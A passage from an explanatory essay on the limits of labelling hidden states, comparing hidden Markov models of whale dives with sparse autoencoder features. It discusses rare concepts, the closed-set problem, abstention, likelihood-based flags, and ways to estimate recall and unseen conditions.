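An HMM has as many states as the modeller gives it, but an SAE may have no feature for a rare concept. Using bird photographs, for example, Klotz and colleagues matched the attribute "purple underparts" to a group of up to three features from an SAE with 256 features. None of the four images that activated the group most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts. They blame the attribute's rarity, since very few of the photographs show it and the SAE had little to learn it from.

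That explanation is plausible, but one example can't establish it. The SAE had fewer features than the 312 attributes in the data set, so it would have had to omit or combine some even if all had been common. The matching also had few positive examples, so it could have picked the wrong features when better ones existed.

A probe can help separate these possibilities. If it detects purple underparts in new photographs, the next step is to look for the concept in other features or a larger dictionary. If it fails, the result is ambiguous, because the probe also had very few positive examples.

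Artificial data avoids the problem, since the researchers know every feature and when it is active. *SynthSAEBench* provides such data, designed to resemble a language model's internal activations. Some of its features tend to occur together, some are special cases of others, and there are more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. When Chanin trained SAEs with 4,096 features on data generated from 16,384 true features, he treated roughly the first 4,096 true features as learned. The remaining 12,288 or so had no SAE feature of their own, so more labelling could not have found one for them.

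A larger dictionary makes room for rare features, but the SAE still has to learn them. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, explain why this is slow. Each training step averages its corrections over a batch of inputs. If a feature is active on a share $\rho$ of inputs and doesn't interact with other features, the correction to its direction is proportional to $\rho$. With learning rate $\eta$, the fraction of the original error that remains after time $t$ is

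$$e^{-\eta\rho t}.$$

A feature active on 1 input in 10,000 therefore takes 100 times as long to halve its error as one active on 1 in 100. If frequency falls in inverse proportion to rank, the slowest of 16,384 features takes at least 16,384 times as long as the fastest. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, reduces this gap, but under simplified conditions the slowest feature still takes at least 128 times as long as the fastest.

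BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, rescales each correction by the features' expected activity under the model. If expected and actual activity match, the factor $\rho$ cancels, and every feature's error shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$. The proof assumes that the batch and the inferred activations stay fixed, which isn't true in real training, so they treat it as a reason to expect better results, which they then test.

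They gave BeFOND and several other methods 16,384 features to learn the 16,384 true features of SynthSAEBench. BeFOND came first on every measure, including the average F1 for the least frequent quarter of the features. The ranking alone can't show that the rescaling helped, because BeFOND also chooses active features differently from ordinary SAEs, using repeated steps in which overlapping features compete to explain the input. A comparison with separately tuned versions that used ordinary gradients does support the rescaling, since BeFOND recovered the features better and with fewer dictionary updates.

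The result shows that a training method can recover more of the rare features when there is room for all of them. However, nobody knows how many features a real language model has, and SynthSAEBench assumes that each one is a fixed direction. Its creators call it a lower-bound test, meaning that a method that fails it is unlikely to work on real models, but passing it is less informative. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND's best single features detected concepts with an accuracy of 0.789, compared with 0.774 for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, but those tasks don't single out rare concepts. Faster learning also doesn't create more examples, so if the training text mentions something twice, the SAE has only two examples of it under any learning rule.

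Rare concepts don't do worse in every respect. Jin and colleagues studied feature absorption in 26 features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE, one for words beginning with each letter. The correlation between a letter's frequency and its absorption rate was slightly positive (Pearson 0.30, $p=0.135$; Spearman 0.40, $p=0.041$), so rarer letters were not more prone to absorption. The rare letters Q, J and X all had absorption rates below 0.1.

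With 26 letters, this is weak evidence that absorption affects common features more than rare ones, but it counts against the opposite idea. Common letters may be more affected because they begin more words frequent enough to have their own features, and so have more exceptions. The finding doesn't contradict the purple-underparts example, because absorption leaves gaps in a feature that exists, while the bird SAE may have had no feature for purple underparts. Words beginning with Q are also not very rare, since 500 million training tokens include a great many of them.

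### A fixed list of names

An HMM also has to assign every dive to one of its existing states, even when the dive reflects a condition outside that list, because its probabilities for each dive must add up to 1. This is called the closed-set problem.

Suppose a model has two states, travelling and foraging, with average depths of 10 and 50 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres in each. A whale tangled in fishing line sinks to 120 metres. At that depth, the foraging density is about 40 billion times lower than at 50 metres, so this is nothing like a foraging dive. But the travelling density is lower still, by a factor of

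$$\exp\!\left(\frac{110^2-70^2}{2\times10^2}\right)=e^{36}\approx 4\times10^{15}.$$

If the two states were equally likely beforehand, the probability of foraging differs from 1 only in the sixteenth decimal place. At 90 metres it would have been further from 1. The model gives foraging a probability closer to 1 as the dive becomes less like those it was trained on.

Ordinary behaviour can be missed in the same way. The model of dive types has no state for searching for salmon while travelling, so it will usually label such a dive "travelling". If the drone observers also had to choose between resting, travelling and foraging, their labels would agree with the model's, and the score would look fine despite the missing state.

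An SAE's training penalises poor reconstruction, so it tends to rebuild an unfamiliar input from the features it already has, even though no feature is required to fire. Those features then fire on something their names don't cover. Matching features to annotations also can't find a concept that isn't annotated, as Klotz and colleagues point out. They suggest that some unmatched features may represent low-level or background properties, but they haven't tested this.

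### Looking for what the list leaves out

Abstention means leaving a dive unnamed unless one state has a probability of, say, 90%. It works for dives that fall between two named states. For example, a person would review the unsuccessful dive with a 0.414 probability of a catch instead of having it counted in a total. Abstention doesn't work for the tangled whale, because the model gives one state a probability close to 1.

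Abstention also removes rare states more often than common ones. If a state covers one dive in 1,000, a dive's measurements must be about 9,000 times as likely under that state as under the alternatives before the state's probability reaches 90%, unless neighbouring dives supply some of the evidence. An analyst can measure accuracy on the dives the model names, but only for states in the labelled set.

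The tangled whale is easy to catch with a different check, which asks how likely the dive is under the whole model. If the row vector $\phi_{t-1}$ holds the state probabilities after dive $t-1$, the density of the next dive is

$$p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})=\phi_{t-1}\,\Gamma P(y_t)\,\mathbf 1.$$

One can set a likelihood threshold that flags the least likely 1% of ordinary held-out dives, then inspect any dive that falls below it. For an SAE, the nearest equivalent is to flag inputs with unusually large reconstruction error.

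Most flags will still be false alarms. If the new condition covers 1 dive in 1,000 and every such dive gets a flag, only about 9% of the flags will be correct. A badly chosen distribution adds false alarms by making ordinary dives in its tails look impossible. A whale searching for salmon at 20 metres gets no flag, because the dive has an ordinary depth and duration. Unflagged dives have familiar measurements, but the behaviour may still be new.

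Another option is to add a spare, unlabelled state to the HMM and see which dives are assigned to it. In the whale model with three dive types, a fourth state would add 12 parameters: five for depth and duration, six for transitions and one for the start. Two or three strange dives can't determine that many. The spare state is more likely to cover part of a common behaviour that the model fits badly, such as the deeper travelling dives. Reducing the weight of unlabelled dives makes a new behaviour harder to find, because those dives are the only evidence for the spare state. Even if the state does capture something new, it may mix several unrelated behaviours, and "bottom" and "chase" show how misleading it can be to name a state without labels. The spare state is therefore best used as a list of dives to inspect.

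All three methods produce candidates that somebody then has to label. Targeted labelling is by far the fastest way to find positives. With the detector described earlier, finding ten true cases would take about 120 labelled firings, compared with 10,000 labels on random examples. But the cases found this way can't be used to estimate recall.

A search that doesn't use the feature can help estimate its recall. Suppose a keyword search finds 20 passages that annotators confirm as true cases, and the feature fires on 12 of them. Its recall is then about 60%, with an interval from 36% to 81%. The true recall is likely to be lower, because keyword searches tend to find obvious cases, which the feature is probably also better at detecting.

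Targeted labelling can't rule out conditions missing from the list, because it covers only the cases somebody thought to check. Random labelling can put an upper limit on how common those conditions are. If annotators may answer "none of these" and never do so in 3,000 random examples, all the unlisted conditions together probably make up less than 1 example in 1,000.

If annotators describe each example in their own words, the Good–Turing estimate goes a step further. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of examples. Four such conditions in 1,000 examples suggest that about 0.4% of all examples belong to conditions that nobody has seen yet. The reason is that a condition with prevalence $p$ is absent from $n$ examples with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the expected share of unseen conditions is

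$$\sum p(1-p)^n.$$

The expected number of conditions seen once, divided by $n$, is $\sum p(1-p)^{n-1}$, which is almost the same. Both methods need independent examples, and both fail if annotators can't tell the conditions apart. For example, a drone observer who mistakes a searching whale for a travelling one will label it "travelling", not "none of these".

When a known concept is too rare to find examples of, the remaining option is to construct them. This is easy with text, harder with photographs, and hardly possible with whale data. It also works best for concepts that aren't very rare. Klotz and colleagues, for example, edited bird photographs to add an attribute, but they chose among the most frequent attributes of each body part and needed real photographs of the attribute to guide the edit.

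Constructed examples also contain errors. In a blind recheck, annotators rejected 10.7% of the edited bird photographs that the automatic classifier had passed. For the everyday scenes, they rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible. They also rejected every pair that was supposed to remove a computer mouse.

A feature that responds to 20 good constructed examples can detect the concept, at least in the form those examples take. Measuring its precision in ordinary data still takes thousands of ordinary negatives.
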